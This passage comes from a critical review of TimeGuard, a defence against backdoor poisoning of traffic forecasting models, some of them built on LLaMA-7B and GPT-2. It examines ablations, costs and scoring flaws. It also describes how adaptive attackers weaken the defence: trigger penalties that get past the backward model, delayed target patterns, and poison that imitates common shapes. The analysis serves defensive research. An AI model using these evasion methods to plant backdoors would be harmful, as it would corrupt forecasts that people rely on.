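| No distance filter at the start | 18.4 | 38.3 | 0.795 |
| Neither of the two starting filters | 18.3 | 38.6 | 0.799 |
| Growth by loss alone | 20.1 | 22.9 | 0.586 |

The defence stopped working when it assigned trust to whole windows instead of individual channels, which is the best evidence that clean channels hide the poison. Letting the pool grow by loss alone, without using distance, also removed most of the protection. The two filters that choose the first trusted windows matter far less. Without either of them the score fell by only 0.009, although *TimeGuard* calls them critical.

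A developer usually doesn't know whether the data are poisoned, so a defence's effect on accuracy when the data are clean also matters. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average clean error by 1.8%. It reduced TimesNet's error slightly but raised FEDformer's by 6.5%, although the paper reports a largest increase of 3.5%.

Training on PEMS03 took 1.58 times as long with TimeGuard (3,372 seconds) as without it (2,134 seconds). On GBA, a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors, it took about 3.5 times as long. TimeGuard's average score on GBA was 0.698, but SimpleTM's error on clean data rose from 32.8 to 39.9, and PDB did better than TimeGuard on SimpleTM.

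TimeGuard also protected AutoTimes, a forecasting method that reuses a pretrained language model. The BackTime attack controlled these forecasters more closely than it did the smaller networks. With LLaMA-7B, the target error on PEMS03 was 6.0 without a defence, 25.8 with PDB and 32.8 with TimeGuard. TimeGuard raised the clean error by 2% and made training take 1.43 times as long. Versions built on GPT-2 and on a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave similar results.

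### BadTime and attackers who know the defence

The researchers also tested a weakened version of the *BadTime* attack, in which the defender, not the attacker, trains the model. They optimised a BadTime trigger, held it fixed and inserted it into the PEMS03 training data.

Against this version, TimeGuard raised the average target error from 20.9 to 38.1, and PDB raised it to 37.9. The reported FDER scores are 0.847 for TimeGuard and 0.715 for PDB, but applying the FDER formula to the errors in the same table gives TimeGuard about 0.73. TimeGuard outperformed PDB mainly on ordinary forecasts, where its clean error was 19.3, compared with 21.7 both for PDB and without a defence. This improvement doesn't raise its FDER, because the formula treats a drop in clean error as no change.

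In a more demanding test, BackTime's attacker knew about the defence and added two penalties when training the trigger generator. One made the trigger easier to predict from the target pattern, to get past the backward model, and the other made the poisoned windows less alike. On PEMS03, these changes made the attack slightly weaker on undefended models, raising its target error from 14.2 to 15.3, but stronger against TimeGuard, where the target error fell from 39.3 to 30.6 and the score from 0.808 to 0.744.

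The adaptive attacker therefore recovered some control while giving up little. The gain was largest with SimpleTM, where the defended target error fell from 36.6 to 22.4. This suggests that BackTime doesn't depend heavily on tight clusters. TimeGuard still removed much of the attack's effect, but the test covered only one adaptive design on one dataset.

Delaying the target pattern might also get around the defence. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the pattern can start five steps into the forecast, where TimeGuard's distance gives a weight of only 0.04. The trigger would still count in full, but the pattern would barely affect the distance. The TimeGuard researchers cite this attack but did not test their defence against it.

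The paper lists poison that imitates common shapes, such as a steady rise, as a limitation. Rejecting windows with these shapes would also remove useful clean data, but keeping them could preserve the backdoor. TimeGuard handled a steadily rising target pattern in the experiments, scoring 0.834 against BackTime on PEMS03, but the trigger in that test didn't imitate a common shape. It scored 0.854 when the trigger was copied from real readings but the target pattern was the usual peak.

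### Far from the target pattern is not close to the truth

FDER rewards any forecast far from the attacker's pattern, even a badly wrong one. Suppose the attacker wants a forecast of 100 cars, the true count is 160, and the undefended model predicts 110, a target error of 10. If a defence changes the forecast to 155, the target error is 55 and the gain is 0.82. If it changes the forecast to 10, the target error is 90 and the gain is 0.89, although the forecast is now 150 below the true count.

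In an appendix, *TimeGuard* argues that a model that is simply bad at forecasting would have a high clean error. But clean error is measured only on inputs without a trigger, so a model could have a low clean error and still produce nonsense whenever the trigger appears.

The results for the random trigger on PEMS03 suggest that something like this happened. In Lin and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, unpoisoned models' forecasts were on average 35.6 from the target pattern and 17.3 from the truth, so the pattern and the truth were at most about 53 apart. TimeGuard's target error was 104.7, so its forecasts would have missed the truth by at least 52, about three times its clean error. This estimate is rough, because the two papers used different sets of models and the clean error covers all channels.

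Such a large error doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because a sudden random change in the last four readings might cause an equally large error in a clean model. These results, like BackTime's own, don't include a test of clean models on triggered inputs.

The paper's headline figure is a 1.96-fold improvement in target error over PDB, averaged across three attacks on PEMS03. The random trigger raises this average considerably, and the improvement for BackTime alone is 1.75-fold. Against BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard's target error of 39.3 is close to the honest models' 35.6, as expected if the backdoor had been removed. On ETTm1, the target error was 1.44 with TimeGuard and 2.58 for Lin and colleagues' honest models, so much of the backdoor may have remained.

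None of the paper's tables compares triggered forecasts with the actual future values, although the test data include those values. The only evidence of how they compare is a plotted example of FEDformer's forecasts on PEMS03 under BackTime's attack. The researchers interpret it as showing that the defended model partly recovers the true trend despite the trigger.
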